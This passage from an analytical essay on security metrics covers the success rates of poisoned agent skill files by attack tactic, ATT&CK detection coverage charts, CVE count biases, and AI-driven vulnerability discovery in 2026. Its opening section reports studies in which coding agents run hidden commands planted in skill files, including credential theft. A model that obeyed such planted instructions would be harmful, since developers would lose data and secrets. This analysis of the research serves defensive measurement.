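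Some of the success rates are uncertain. The 131 Exfiltration runs use only 11 commands, and the descriptions attached to them made little difference to the outcome. Yang and colleagues give a 95% interval of 58.7% to 74.6% for this tactic, but their method treats every run as independent, so the true uncertainty is larger. The Persistence rate is based on only eight commands, while Privilege Escalation has 78, even though MITRE lists more Linux techniques under Persistence (18) than under Privilege Escalation. Many techniques belong to both tactics, and the study's mapping probably put most of the shared ones under Privilege Escalation. A different mapping would change both the number of commands in each tactic and the success rates. Repeating the comparison with the current catalogue would also require sorting the 119 Defense Evasion commands into MITRE's two newer tactics, Stealth and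 Defense Impairment.

Even a perfect rank correlation would not justify using the count as a weight. Defense Evasion has nearly 11 times as many commands as Exfiltration, but its success rate is only 1.35 times as high.

### What the success rate leaves out

The rate covers only cases where a malicious file is already in the project and the user has told the agent to look at its skills. In ordinary use, an agent sees only a skill's name and a short description until it decides to open the full file (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026, *Skill-Inject*). *SkillHarm* (Ning, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in eight combinations of model and agent software, counting an attack as successful only if the harm occurred on an isolated test system. For Gemini CLI with Gemini 3 Flash, the model that Yang and colleagues used, the main set of attacks succeeded in 63.8% of all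 runs but in 81.7% of the runs where the agent used the poisoned file.

Even less is known about how often developers come across a malicious file. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen et al., 2026) collected 98,380 skills from two public registries and searched them for suspicious patterns. The study ran the 4,287 matches in isolation with fake passwords as bait, then reviewed by hand those that misbehaved. This confirmed 157 malicious skills, or 0.16% of the collection. The true share is probably higher, because the study did not run skills that matched no pattern. By contrast, *SkillGate* (2026) cites a report of 1,184 malicious packages in a single registry, ClawHub, or roughly 20% of its listed skills. Other published figures fall between these two or higher, but many count something else. For example, the 26.1% that *Context Matters* (2026) quotes from another survey is the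 share of skills with a security vulnerability, whether deliberate or accidental.

The choice of registry changes the risk of a successful attack more than a hundredfold, while the choice of tactic changes it by about a third. If a developer installs one skill at random and uses it under the study's conditions, the chance of a successful attack is between 0.11% and 0.15% with the base rate from Liu and colleagues, and between 13% and 18% with the ClawHub base rate. Each range reflects the different success rates of the tactics. Developers don't install skills at random, so a better estimate would need download counts for each malicious skill.

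Two agents are also too few to represent coding agents in general. Schmotz and colleagues tested instructions so harmful that an agent should always refuse them, and found success rates from 8.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 68.3% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini. The order of the categories can also differ between agents. Ning and colleagues break down results by 12 types of harm for six agents, and data exfiltration has the lowest rate for only two of them. Its rate ranges from 17.6% for Qwen-3.6 27B to 82.4% for GPT-5.4.

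Yang and colleagues found only one run out of 5,629 in which they could confirm that the hidden command was executed. They blame the two-minute limit and the restricted test environment, which cut agents off before they could finish. This is plausible because Ning and colleagues found real effects in most of their Gemini runs. But with only one confirmed execution, the exploitability rate measures willingness to run a command. Yang and colleagues call their rates a lower bound on the risk because a cleverer disguise might work more often. That is hard to accept, since the measure counts an announced intention as a success.

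### Why Exfiltration could still matter most

The exploitability rate doesn't account for severity. A Discovery command that lists the programs on a computer counts as one success, and so does an Exfiltration command that sends a company's cloud password to an attacker.

Initial Access has the highest success rate in the study, at 91.2%, which is 1.36 times the rate for Exfiltration. If attackers tried both equally often, Exfiltration would have the higher expected harm once its average success did more than 1.36 times as much damage. For Qwen alone the threshold is about 2.3 times. For Gemini the two rates are nearly equal, so almost any extra damage would be enough. The damage from different attacks can easily vary by a factor of a hundred or more, so severity is likely to outweigh these differences in success rate.

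Attackers may not try both categories equally often, but evidence on real malicious skills also points towards theft. Liu and colleagues confirmed 157 cases, in which the two main strategies were stealing credentials and manipulating the agent's behaviour. But one attacker was responsible for 54.1% of the cases, so the mix could change quickly.

On company networks in general, Initial Access and Discovery probably matter more than their direct damage suggests, because an attacker usually has to get in and look around before stealing anything. This argument is weaker for skill files. The agent already runs with the developer's permissions and can read the developer's files, so a single hidden command can go straight to the theft.

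Exfiltration may not be the right first priority for every defender. Impact attacks, which include destroying data, succeed 72.3% of the time, and they could easily cost a company with poor backups and few secrets more than exfiltration would.

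## Detection coverage: what a filled-in technique chart measures

Defenders also count techniques when they report how much of a catalogue they can detect. MITRE publishes ATT&CK as a chart, with a column for each tactic and a square for each technique. A security team colours in a square if it has a detection rule for that technique, meaning a search that raises an alert when certain activity appears in a computer's logs. Detection coverage is the share of coloured squares:

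detection coverage = techniques with at least one rule ÷ techniques in the catalogue

For example, one rule in the security product Carbon Black checks for the use of a Windows program called wevtutil to clear a computer's logs, which intruders do to hide their tracks. The rule is labelled Indicator Removal, so it fills in that square, even though intruders can remove traces in many other ways. Some charts also use shading to show how many rules a technique has. TeskaLabs, which makes security monitoring software, colours a technique grey if it has no rules, green if it has one, and darker green if it has more.

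### Coverage as a selling point

In the main independent study of these charts, *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, Virkud, Inam and colleagues (2024) at the University of Illinois found at least 19 security vendors that used ATT&CK in their advertising. Vectra AI claimed over 90% coverage, and CrowdStrike claimed 99% "detection coverage" in one of MITRE's product evaluations. Microsoft (2018) wrote that its product had shown "comprehensive coverage of attacker techniques across the entire attack chain" in an earlier evaluation. That evaluation used techniques common to a single hacking group, APT3, so at most it could show comprehensive coverage of that group's methods.

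A company that assesses cyber risk told Virkud and colleagues that its customers often chose products by their advertised coverage, and took 90% coverage to mean 90% secure. In its *Baseline for Detection Coverage (MITRE ATT&CK)*, the Western Australian government's WA SOC says that outside security providers should report their detection coverage every month.

Immersive Labs' *Visualize your AI threat defense coverage against MITRE ATLAS* (2026) advertises the same kind of chart for ATLAS. The chart covers all 16 tactics in red, amber and green, and is advertised as giving "an instant picture of your defensive capabilities". Its colours show which practical exercises a customer's staff have completed. The company is open about this, and training records are useful, but they are not evidence of detection. A customer could turn the square for LLM Prompt Injection green without having any rule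 that detects prompt injection.

### What the products covered

Virkud and colleagues compared the rules of three commercial products that monitor companies' computers (Carbon Black, Splunk and Elastic) as they stood in October 2022. They also examined Sigma, a free collection of rules with hundreds of contributors. They left out rules without an ATT&CK label, as well as commercial rules that the vendor had retired or not finished. At the time, ATT&CK listed 191 techniques for company networks. The study ignored sub-techniques because the vendors rarely used them as labels.

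| | Carbon Black | Splunk | Elastic | Sigma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled rules | 867 | 911 | 473 | 2,195 |
| Techniques with a rule | 105 | 100 | 92 | 151 |
| Coverage | 55% | 52% | 48% | 79% |
| Coverage by high-priority rules | 46% | 25% | 26% | 62% |

The last row counts only rules that their authors scored as high or critical. Analysts usually receive more alerts than they can investigate, so they are likely to neglect alerts from lower-scored rules. One Splunk rule raises an alert whenever anyone runs curl or wget, two ordinary programs for downloading files. Splunk gives it a risk score of 1 out of 100, yet that rule alone would colour in Ingress Tool Transfer, the technique of bringing hacking tools into a network.

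The fall to 25% or 26% applies only to Splunk and Elastic, although the study's summary presents it as a general finding. Carbon Black's figure, which is based on severity scores because the vendor publishes no risk scores, fell only from 55% to 46%. Vendors also assign the scores using their judgement, so the last row is a poor basis for ranking the products.

More rules did not add much coverage. Splunk had nearly twice as many as Elastic but covered only eight more techniques, since vendors often write extra rules for techniques they already cover. Carbon Black had 142 rules for one technique, in which an attacker uses trusted Windows programs to run malicious code. Products with similar totals can also cover different techniques. Of the 13 techniques under Impact, 12 had rules in at least one of the three commercial products, but only one had rules in all three.

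None of the three had a rule for 53 of the techniques (28%). Three researchers read MITRE's descriptions of these and agreed on likely reasons, sometimes more than one per technique. For 21 of them, the available detection methods work badly, and MITRE acknowledges this in its descriptions of 14 of those. In Execution Guardrails, for example, malware checks that it has reached its intended victim before it runs, which looks much like an ordinary program checking what computer it is on. Thirteen techniques target something other than the monitored computer, such as a cloud server, and eight take place on outside platforms, as when an attacker studies a company's social media. Nine depend on which applications the customer uses, and for nine MITRE's advice is too vague to turn into a rule. The other reasons each applied to four techniques or fewer, and the researchers could not explain two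 of the gaps.

To reach 100% coverage, a vendor would therefore have to write rules that mostly raise false alarms, or rules for events that its software cannot detect. Rules of the first kind would fill in more of the chart but make the product worse, so the low coverage in the table partly reflects good judgement.

### The same attack in different squares

Coverage also depends on which label a rule's writer chooses. Virkud and colleagues searched the rules' descriptions for named threats, such as a piece of malware, a hacking group or a vulnerability, and found 37 that at least two of the commercial products had rules for. For 19 of these (51%), no two products shared a technique label, and the labels matched completely for only one. The products agreed on 37 of the 296 labels (12.5%). For the nine threats with rules in all three products, the three agreed on 4 of 141 labels (2.8%).

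These figures probably exaggerate the disagreement about identical behaviour, because two vendors' rules for the hacking group FIN7 may look for different actions. The study does not give a rate of disagreement for rules that detect the same action, but it gives examples. Elastic and Splunk have almost identical rules that detect when someone runs nslookup, a Windows program that finds the address of a website, with certain options. Elastic labels its rule Application Layer Protocol, under Command and Control, so an analyst using it would suspect that an attacker was sending the computer instructions. Splunk labels its rule Exfiltration Over Alternative Protocol, under Exfiltration, so an analyst using it would suspect data theft.

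The problem is hard to fix because either label is defensible. A company that bought both products could fill in two squares but detect almost nothing more than it would with one. The three commercial products together cover 138 techniques, or 72%, and a consultant could use that figure to recommend buying a second one. Some of the increase in coverage would be real and some would come from labelling, but you can't tell from the chart how much. A single rule can also have several labels, such as the six on a Splunk rule that looks for certain system programs starting the command tool PowerShell.

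MITRE staff told Virkud and colleagues that inconsistent labels may not be a problem and could even be good. The researchers agree that this is true for experienced analysts, since two labels can describe different aspects of one attack. But a percentage of techniques covered means little if the same rule can count towards different techniques.

The percentage also changes as the catalogue grows. If Carbon Black still covered the same 105 techniques out of the 227 now in ATT&CK, its coverage would have fallen from 55% to 46% without any change to its rules. The study's percentages are four years old and cover only products whose rules the researchers could see. Its finding that the labels are ambiguous is more likely to still hold than its exact numbers.

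### Rules that never raise an alert

The Illinois study examined rules as vendors supply them, but rules can stop working once a company installs them. *Threat detection dashboards are masking security coverage gaps* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the security company Conifers assessed 14,652 rules and found that, for its average customer, 47% needed attention. Some had conditions that could never be true, and others searched the wrong table or relied on data that had stopped arriving. The customers' dashboards still showed all of them as deployed.

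Conifers is trying to win customers, which gives it an incentive to report a high figure, and its 47% includes rules that merely duplicate others. Duplicates waste analysts' time and would darken a square on a chart like TeskaLabs', but they don't leave an attack undetected. The share of completely broken rules is probably much lower. UnderDefense (2026), another security vendor, cites a CardinalOps report on more than 13,000 rules in use, of which 13% would never raise an alert. Even 13% would be enough to make some coloured squares show coverage that doesn't exist, especially for techniques with only one rule. In the Illinois study, between 10% and 13% of techniques had exactly one.

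### Implementation coverage and detection quality

A detection rule that works may still detect only one version of a technique. Forrester's *The MITRE ATT&CK Framework Is Not A Bingo Card* therefore treats coverage as the most that a product's detections might achieve. In September 2026, as part of the Summiting the Pyramid project, MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense proposed two measures to replace the plain coloured square. *Beyond the Heatmap* (Feffer, 2026) explains both measures.

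The first measure, implementation coverage, starts from a list of implementations, the distinct ways of carrying out a technique. Reaching the same result through a different part of Windows counts as a new implementation, but renaming a malicious file does not.

implementation coverage = known implementations that the rules can observe ÷ all known implementations

The second measure, detection quality, combines robustness and precision. Robustness is how hard it is for an attacker to avoid producing the signal a rule detects. Precision is how well that signal separates attacks from normal activity, and one simple way to express it is the share of alerts that are real attacks.

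Scheduled Task, a sub-technique in which an attacker sets a program to run later or at regular intervals, shows how the measures work. Feffer lists several ways to do this in Windows. An attacker can use the command-line program schtasks.exe, use PowerShell, or write the task directly into the Registry, the database where Windows keeps its settings. Assume for simplicity that these three are the only ones. Suppose also that in one month attackers create six tasks on a company's computers, two by each method, while legitimate software creates 594, including 18 with schtasks.exe and none by writing directly to the Registry. The company could choose any of three rules:

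| Rule raises an alert on | Implementation coverage | Attacks detected | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A schtasks.exe command | 1/3 | 2 of 6 | 18 | 10% |
| The Windows log entry for a new task | 2/3 | 4 of 6 | 594 | 0.7% |
| A new task in the Registry | 3/3 | 6 of 6 | 594 | 1% |

Any of the three rules would turn the square green. The first produces a manageable number of alerts but misses four attacks, and an attacker can avoid it by switching to PowerShell. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense likewise rates the command line as easier to avoid than the log entry. The second rule misses the two attacks that write to the Registry directly, because doing so bypasses the part of Windows that makes the log entry. The third rule is the hardest to avoid, because every method leaves a task in the Registry, but its six real alerts come with 594 false ones.

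The team could narrow the third rule to tasks that run a program from a temporary folder. This would remove most of the false alarms, but an attacker could then avoid the rule by moving the program to another folder. For some techniques, no single log contains enough information to avoid both false alarms and missed attacks. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense calls a technique ambiguous when the activity it leaves behind does not show whether the person responsible meant harm, and advises defenders to look at what happened before and after.

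The Center for Threat-Informed Defense has also applied its new approach to 144 Sigma rules that use Windows security logs. Its *Putting Detection Coverage to the Test* concludes that ATT&CK labels alone do not show how deep or how good the coverage is. This agrees with the Illinois study, although the 144 rules use only one family of logs and are a small fraction of all Sigma rules.

The new measures have some of the old weaknesses. The Center built its list of implementations from ATT&CK's examples and the tests in Atomic Red Team, and used a language model for much of the sorting. The list therefore omits implementations that nobody has published, and the fraction would change if an editor split PowerShell into two implementations. The robustness and precision scores come from a standard table, but the actual number of false alarms depends on what software a company runs. Even so, a team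 that scores 2/8 on a technique can see which six implementations to work on next, which a green square doesn't show.

### An 80% chart that misses most attacks

Suppose a team's chart has ten techniques and the team has rules for eight of them, so its coverage is 80%. One of the eight is Scheduled Task, which now has eight known implementations, and the team's rules detect two of those. The rules for the other seven covered techniques are perfect.

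Attackers use these techniques 200 times in a year. Scheduled Task accounts for 160 of those uses, spread evenly over its eight implementations. Attackers use each of the other seven covered techniques four times and each of the two uncovered techniques six times. The team detects 40 uses of Scheduled Task and all 28 uses of the other seven, for a total of 68 out of 200.

The team has time to write two more rules. Each can fully detect either one uncovered technique or one more implementation of Scheduled Task.

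| | Coverage on the chart | Attacker actions detected |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 80% | 68 of 200 (34%) |
| Rules for the two uncovered techniques | 100% | 80 of 200 (40%) |
| Rules for two more ways to schedule a task | 80% | 108 of 200 (54%) |

A team whose manager rewards coverage will choose the option in the second row. The option in the third row detects 28 more attacker actions for the same amount of work, but it would not change the chart.

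The result depends heavily on how often attackers use each implementation. If 90% of the scheduled tasks came from the two implementations that the team already detects, the team would catch 172 of the 200 actions, and its 80% chart would slightly understate its performance. The two uncovered techniques would then be a reasonable place to start. Neither coverage nor implementation coverage includes these frequencies, which have to come from data on real attacks.

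### Which uses survive

People who defend coverage charts usually say the charts were meant to expose gaps and give analysts what MITRE (2019) calls a common language, not to produce a score. In its guidelines, MITRE warns users not to shout "Bingo" when they have covered a technique. One vendor in the Illinois study welcomed the findings, and its marketing staff hoped the study would counterbalance the emphasis on coverage in published product reviews.

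The best-supported use of these charts is finding gaps. A blank square is more reliable than a coloured one, which shows only that some rule exists, and that rule may be broken, noisy or easy to avoid. The three commercial products together covered only 4 of the 10 techniques under Reconnaissance and 2 of the 7 under Resource Development. A company that relied on them could see from the chart that it would get little warning that an attack was being prepared. It could then buy another kind of tool or accept the gap.

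Blank squares still need checking. Some, like Execution Guardrails, may not be worth filling, and others are blank because of how rules are labelled. Elastic's nslookup rule doesn't fill the square for the Exfiltration technique, although it would catch nearly the same commands as Splunk's. Removing techniques that don't apply, such as attacks on equipment the company doesn't own, also helps. When Conifers counted only the techniques relevant to each customer, it found average protection of 64%, according to Markovic.

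The chart works best as a shared vocabulary within one team that agrees on how to label its rules. The team can compare this month's chart with last month's if both use the same version of ATT&CK. Comparing two vendors' percentages is much less reliable because their labels rarely match. For the same reason, insurers should be wary of using coverage to set premiums, which Virkud and colleagues warn may happen soon.

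The charts are also useful for planning tests. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Defenses in Summary* suggests recording which techniques a team can detect, then regularly testing those detections with simulated attacks. SCYTHE, a security vendor, sells rules that must detect an Atomic Red Team test before release, and describes the result as a tested heatmap. This would catch many broken rules. But SpecterOps' *Part 13* (2024) argues that a single test is insufficient because different tools carry out the same behaviour in different ways. A rule that detects schtasks.exe would pass a test that uses schtasks.exe and still miss other ways of creating a scheduled task.

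Testing an ATLAS chart is harder because there are fewer ready-made attacks to run. In May 2026 Cunningham said MITRE's work on simulated attacks against AI systems had reached its initial scenarios, including prompt injection against company chatbots. The code was still awaiting public release. Until such tests are widely available, a company that wants to know whether it can detect an attack on its AI systems will mostly have to write the attack itself.

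If a manager or regulator requires a monthly figure, details about a few important techniques would be more useful than one percentage for the whole chart. ServiceNow's *MITRE-ATT&CK Scoring definition* (2026) provides some of this detail by scoring each technique on a scale, where 1 means that basic rules cover very little of the technique. If a team reports that it can detect two of eight known ways to schedule a task, and last tested both in March, the reader can ask about those specifics.

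## Software vulnerability counts: the older version of the same problem

People argued about security totals long before ATLAS existed. Ordinary software has had a public list of vulnerabilities since 1999, and journalists, vendors and researchers have used the number of entries to judge products and compare years. The list is in some ways a better test case than a technique catalogue, because it has far more entries, each one concerns particular products, and several organisations record which of the flaws attackers have used.

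### How a flaw becomes a CVE record

A flaw gets a CVE identifier only if someone finds it and reports it. In *Buying Into the Bias*, Christey and Martin (2013), who each helped run a vulnerability database, describe the steps. A researcher chooses a piece of software and searches it with the skills and tools they have. If they find a flaw, they decide whether to tell the vendor and whether to publish it. The people who run a database add the flaw only if they notice the announcement, believe it and decide that it meets their criteria.

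A report can drop out at any of these steps. A researcher who wrote on the security company Tripwire's blog in January 2017 had obtained hundreds of CVE identifiers that MITRE never published. The vendors had not publicly acknowledged the flaws, and the researcher had no time to write a separate post about each one.

The number of entries in CVE, a public list of known software vulnerabilities, measures the flaws that people found and reported, which may be a tiny share of those that exist. In a 2019 column for USENIX, a computing association, the security researcher Dan Geer assumed that programmers write 100 billion lines of code a year, with 40 flaws per thousand lines, and that 1% of flaws are vulnerabilities. This gives 40 million new vulnerabilities a year. The CVE list gained 14,714 entries in 2017, or one for every 2,700 new vulnerabilities on this estimate. Geer's inputs are guesses,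 but even if the result were a hundred times too high, the year's entries would cover less than 4% of new vulnerabilities. The number of entries added each year could double because programmers created twice as many vulnerabilities, or because researchers found 0.08% of them instead of 0.04%.

### Four kinds of bias

Christey and Martin divide the distortions in these figures into four kinds. One is selection bias, which comes from what researchers choose to examine. In August 2008, one researcher with a simple method found so many symlink flaws that they formed a spike in ten years of data. (A symlink is a file that points to another file, and a program that follows one carelessly can overwrite the wrong file.) Programmers had not suddenly started making this mistake, so anyone who used the 2008 figures to decide which flaws were becoming more common would mostly have been measuring one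 person's project. *Vulnerability Type Distributions in CVE* (2006), an earlier analysis of the list, sensibly describes its main subject as trends in research.

Publication bias affects vulnerability counts. One prominent researcher published many flaws in the control systems in factories and power stations, then began keeping new ones private to give his business an advantage. Withholding flaws lowers the public count without removing any of them, and probably leaves the owners of those systems worse off.

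Christey and Martin coined the term "abstraction bias" for the bias that comes from how a database divides flaws into entries. One database might give ten flaws a single identifier while another gives them ten, just as MITRE can make one technique or several out of the same behaviour. Data from OSVDB, the database that Martin worked on, showed how this could affect a trend. The research company NSS Labs had used CVE data to report that disclosures declined for five years before rising in 2012. OSVDB tried to give every flaw its own entry, whereas one CVE could cover 66 flaws or more. OSVDB's total rose 12% in the middle of the supposed decline, from 7,879 in 2009 to 8,835 in 2010. Some of the disagreement may have another cause, since the two databases also covered different announcements.

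Measurement bias covers mistakes in analysing a flaw. When an announcement is vague, databases often score the flaw for the worst possible impact, so a badly written report can make a flaw look more serious than a careful report would.

These biases would matter less for trends if they stayed constant. If every CVE covered two flaws, the totals would be half the true number but would still rise and fall with it. Geer makes this point in the USENIX column and concludes that the error in CVE data is almost certainly not constant. He attributes the large jump in 2017 mainly to embarrassing congressional hearings in late 2016, which put pressure on the people running the list.

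### The "most vulnerable product"

Every January, news outlets used to name the previous year's most vulnerable product, based on totals from CVE Details, a website that sorts CVE entries by product. They named Internet Explorer for 2014, Apple's OS X for 2015 and Google's Android for 2016. These rankings were close to meaningless, for reasons explained in the Tripwire post.

One reason is that products share code. Flaws in software that Samsung wrote for its Galaxy phones counted towards Android's total, although no other Android phone had them. Android is built on the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, but some kernel flaws that attackers could exploit on Android counted only towards Linux. Chrome and Apple's Safari browser once shared a component called WebKit, and researchers who examined Chrome often found flaws that affected both. CVE Details typically listed these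 under Chrome alone. Because the errors go in both directions, there is no simple way to correct the ranking.

Counts also differ because people search some products for flaws more than others. Much of Android's code is public, which makes it easier to examine, and Google pays people who report flaws in it. Both policies probably make Android safer, but they also raise its count. A vendor that hides its code and discourages researchers would rank better.

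A product's history might still be informative, though security specialists have disagreed about this for at least twenty years. *On product vulnerability history and vulnerability complexity* (Christey, 2006) argued that a long record of bugs should not count against a product's current security. Christey preferred to ask who had examined the software, how thoroughly, and how complex the remaining flaws were. The mail program Sendmail had a notorious record, but its then-recent flaws were hard to spot, which suggests that researchers had already removed the easy ones.

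Cowan (2006), in a reply with the same title, considered past vulnerabilities a very good predictor of future security. Cowan argued that a product's security changes only when something else does, such as a new maintainer taking over, and even then slowly. This is plausible, since a team that has been careless for ten years is likely to be careless next year. But a vulnerability count can show that a team was careless only if researchers searched its product about as hard as the products it is compared with. The January rankings included no check of search effort.

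### Type recidivism

The article in Communications of the ACM that compared two aircraft mechanics also objects to counting vulnerabilities because those in the public record have usually been fixed. It compares a fix to a mouse caught in a trap, which shows that the house had mice but also that the trap works. An empty trap may only have the wrong bait. Counting fixes against a team also discourages it from looking for flaws. At a workshop, the article's author asked a professional developer what it would have taken to find a certain flaw in Tomcat, a widely used web server. The developer said it would have meant going beyond the normal task list, then persuading colleagues and finally management, and could not imagine anyone at the company doing it.

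The article proposes measuring how often a project repeats its mistakes:

type recidivism = reported vulnerabilities of a type the project has had before ÷ all reported vulnerabilities

The types can come from the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public classification of software mistakes. Suppose a web server and a photo library receive the following reports in their first year.

| | Web server | Photo library |
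|---|---|---|
| Reported vulnerabilities | 20 | 8 |
| Different types | 12 | 2 |
| Repeats of an earlier type | 8 | 6 |
| Type recidivism | 40% | 75% |

The first vulnerability of each type is not a repeat, so the web server has 20 − 12 = 8 repeats and the photo library has 8 − 2 = 6. By the plain count, the web server looks two and a half times worse. By type recidivism, the photo library looks worse. Seven of its eight flaws were integer overflows, in which a calculation produces a number too large for the space reserved for it. The team has been patching these one at a time when it should probably change how the library handles numbers. A project with no reports gets no score, since the formula would divide by zero. This is an advantage, because a product that nobody has examined can't get a perfect score.

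The measure also has problems. Suppose the photo library's team responds to its score by reviewing all its number handling, and finds 12 more integer overflows. Every one is a repeat, so the library's type recidivism rises from 75% to 90% (18 out of 20), even though the team is now dealing with the problem. The score also depends on how finely the classification's editors divide the types. If they split integer overflows into three types, and the original seven overflows included all three, the library would have four types and four repeats, and its original score would fall from 75% to 50%.

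Older projects also tend to score worse because they run out of new types of flaw. If a product can have only 50 types, at least 95% of its first 1,000 reports must repeat an earlier type. Type recidivism is therefore best for prompting a team to look at its own recurring mistakes, and would be a poor way to rank projects.

### 2026 as a natural experiment

In 2026 the amount of searching for vulnerabilities changed abruptly, while much of the software being searched was years old. The year is therefore a useful but imperfect natural experiment in what drives vulnerability counts.

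The CVE list passed 100,000 new vulnerabilities for 2026 in mid-November, more than twice the total for all of 2025, according to figures from the security company VulnCheck in Loupia (2026), *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025*. VulnCheck attributes most of the discoveries to researchers using AI. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, gives slightly lower figures from the tracking site CVE.ICU: 97,664 for 2026 by 14 November and 48,150 for 2025. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* reported a forecast of about 66,000 for the whole year, but the list had exceeded that by half before the end of November.

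Cyber Daily's *AI revolution?* (2026) quotes GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, on a fourfold rise in reported vulnerabilities in the first three months of the year. Unlike the symlink spike of 2008, this rise came from many people. The number of people reporting vulnerabilities more than doubled, and none accounted for more than about 3% of the total.

Some of the growth was clerical. Help Net Security notes that GitHub and VulnCheck had both added old records missing from the list. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) adds that the organisations that assign CVE identifiers were clearing backlogs, and that many open-source projects were getting sustained attention for the first time. Neither source gives a figure for these effects, so they can't be subtracted from the total.

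If new vulnerabilities were mostly unimportant ones that only a tireless machine would bother to find, the share that attackers exploit should have fallen sharply. According to Cornelißen, VulnCheck found that it stayed at about 1.4%. A stable share of a growing total means a growing number of exploited flaws:

- 2025: 48,150 × 1.4% ≈ 670
- 2026 to mid-November: 97,664 × 1.4% ≈ 1,370

The second result closely matches the 1,363 entries for 2026 in VulnCheck's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. Taken at face value, this is good evidence for counting, because the number of vulnerabilities that attackers used roughly doubled as the number of known vulnerabilities doubled.

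Other evidence is less clear. Woollacott (2026), *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, reports that Google's security researchers counted an average of 10.5 newly exploited vulnerabilities a month in 2025 and 18 a month between January and August 2026, a rise of 71%. But VulnCheck's total is equivalent to about 130 a month, roughly seven times Google's 2026 figure. The two must be using different definitions or sources, so the 1.4% depends partly on how hard someone looked for signs of exploitation.

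However, The Next Web reported VulnCheck figures from the summer showing that roughly 200 CVEs had been exploited within 31 days of publication, compared with 196 in 2024 and 194 in 2025. If all three figures cover the same part of the year, the number exploited this quickly had hardly increased. Help Net Security likewise reported that the number of flaws needing urgent repair was staying flat. Both reports predate most of the surge, and attackers may have needed more time. Attackers have also had only a few weeks to exploit vulnerabilities published in October, so the final share for 2026 could be higher than 1.4%.

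Google's figures also suggest one way the count and the risk could be connected. Zero-days, flaws that attackers use before a fix exists, rose from about 8 to 11 a month. Subtracting these from the total leaves exploited flaws that already had a fix, which rose from about 2.5 to 7 a month and account for more than half of the total increase. Attackers can learn where to look from a published flaw, and publication only helps people who install the fix. More disclosures could therefore cause more attacks even if the software is getting safer.

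The delay before attacks also seems to be shrinking. VulnCheck's median time from publication to exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026, according to Cornelißen. The surge may explain some of this drop, because when a larger share of known flaws is new, a larger share of the exploited ones will be new too.

Even if the share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit were stable, the count would not measure harm. A vulnerability used once against an embassy and one used against 100,000 companies each add one to the number exploited. The count also doesn't help defenders decide what to fix first. If a company fixed 1,000 of the year's vulnerabilities at random, attackers would have used about 14 of them. Severity scores and forecasts of exploitation are meant to help defenders do better than random selection.

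### From findings to fixes

The surge also shows up in vendors' updates. The Star's *AI finding twice as many cyber flaws in 2026* (2026) reports that Oracle fixed 1,449 vulnerabilities in its July 2026 update, compared with 309 in the same update a year earlier, and that Microsoft disclosed 642 security bugs. Oracle's count doesn't show whether a customer's risk rose or fell. Customers who installed the July update were presumably safer than before, with up to 1,449 fewer flaws, while those who didn't were in more danger, since attackers could now study the fixes.

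Vendors at least count flaws that they have repaired. Totals for AI models can count findings at a much earlier stage, such as before anyone has checked them. In a trial by GitHub and Microsoft, AI produced thousands of raw findings in six open-source projects, and checking reduced these to 99 reports (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*).

The largest public example is Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026 to let companies and open-source projects search critical software with its Mythos model. Anthropic reports some of the flaws to open-source projects itself and keeps a public ledger of them. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives these figures for early November:

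| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Findings | 37,966 |
| Findings made public | 7,349 |
| Findings marked as duplicates | 1,654 |
| CVE identifiers credited to Anthropic | 442 |
| Findings withdrawn | 419 |
| Findings marked fixed | 217 |
| Credited CVEs known to be exploited | 2 |

Someone could quote the first row to show that AI had transformed security, or the sixth to show the opposite. Between September and November, the ledger gained nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes.

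Dividing 217 by 37,966 gives a repair rate of 0.6%, but this is unfair to the maintainers of open-source projects, who can't fix flaws that nobody has told them about. A better denominator is the number of flaws reported to them. Poireault (2026) writes in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that Anthropic had reported 4,866 flaws besides the 217 that were fixed, so maintainers had fixed about 4% of the flaws they knew about.

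The real figure is probably higher. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked VulnCheck's criticism against Anthropic's data and found that some of it was based on a misreading. The ledger leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products. The 442 CVE identifiers also suggest that the ledger is out of date, since vendors usually publish a CVE when a fix is ready.

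The quality of the findings is also disputed. Anthropic says 94.2% of its findings are genuine, but according to VulnCheck, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, did not accept 19 of 34 published reports as vulnerabilities. Both figures could be correct if curl is unusual, or if many of the rejected reports described real bugs that don't affect security.

Unfixed findings are still a reason for concern. Ozment (2007), in *Vulnerability Discovery & Software Security*, found strong anecdotal evidence that people working independently discover the same vulnerabilities. An attacker with a similar model might therefore find the unfixed flaws in the ledger. Two of the 442 CVEs are known to have been exploited, fewer than the six expected from a 1.4% share, but most of the 442 are recent.

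### Counting within one product

The case for counting vulnerabilities is strongest when the counts track one product over time. If the product has a limited number of flaws and people keep removing them, the remaining ones should become harder to find, and a falling count would show that the product is getting safer.

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla could not rule out that researchers keep finding flaws in a given piece of software at a constant rate for years. If they do, finding and fixing flaws does little to reduce the supply available to attackers.

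Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Milk or Wine*, tested the idea on OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers are known for their attention to security. They followed fifteen versions over seven and a half years. A total count would have mixed old flaws with those in newly added features, so they worked out when each flaw had entered the code. In the latest version, 61% of the lines predated the first version in the study and had not changed since. Of the reported vulnerabilities, 62% were already present in that first version. They found strong statistical evidence that these older vulnerabilities were being reported less often over time.

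In his later dissertation, which extends the data to eight years, Ozment uses the Laplace test to look for such a trend. The test checks whether reports cluster early or late in the period. With *N* reports over a period of length *T*, the formula is:

U = (average report time − T/2) ÷ (T ÷ √(12N))

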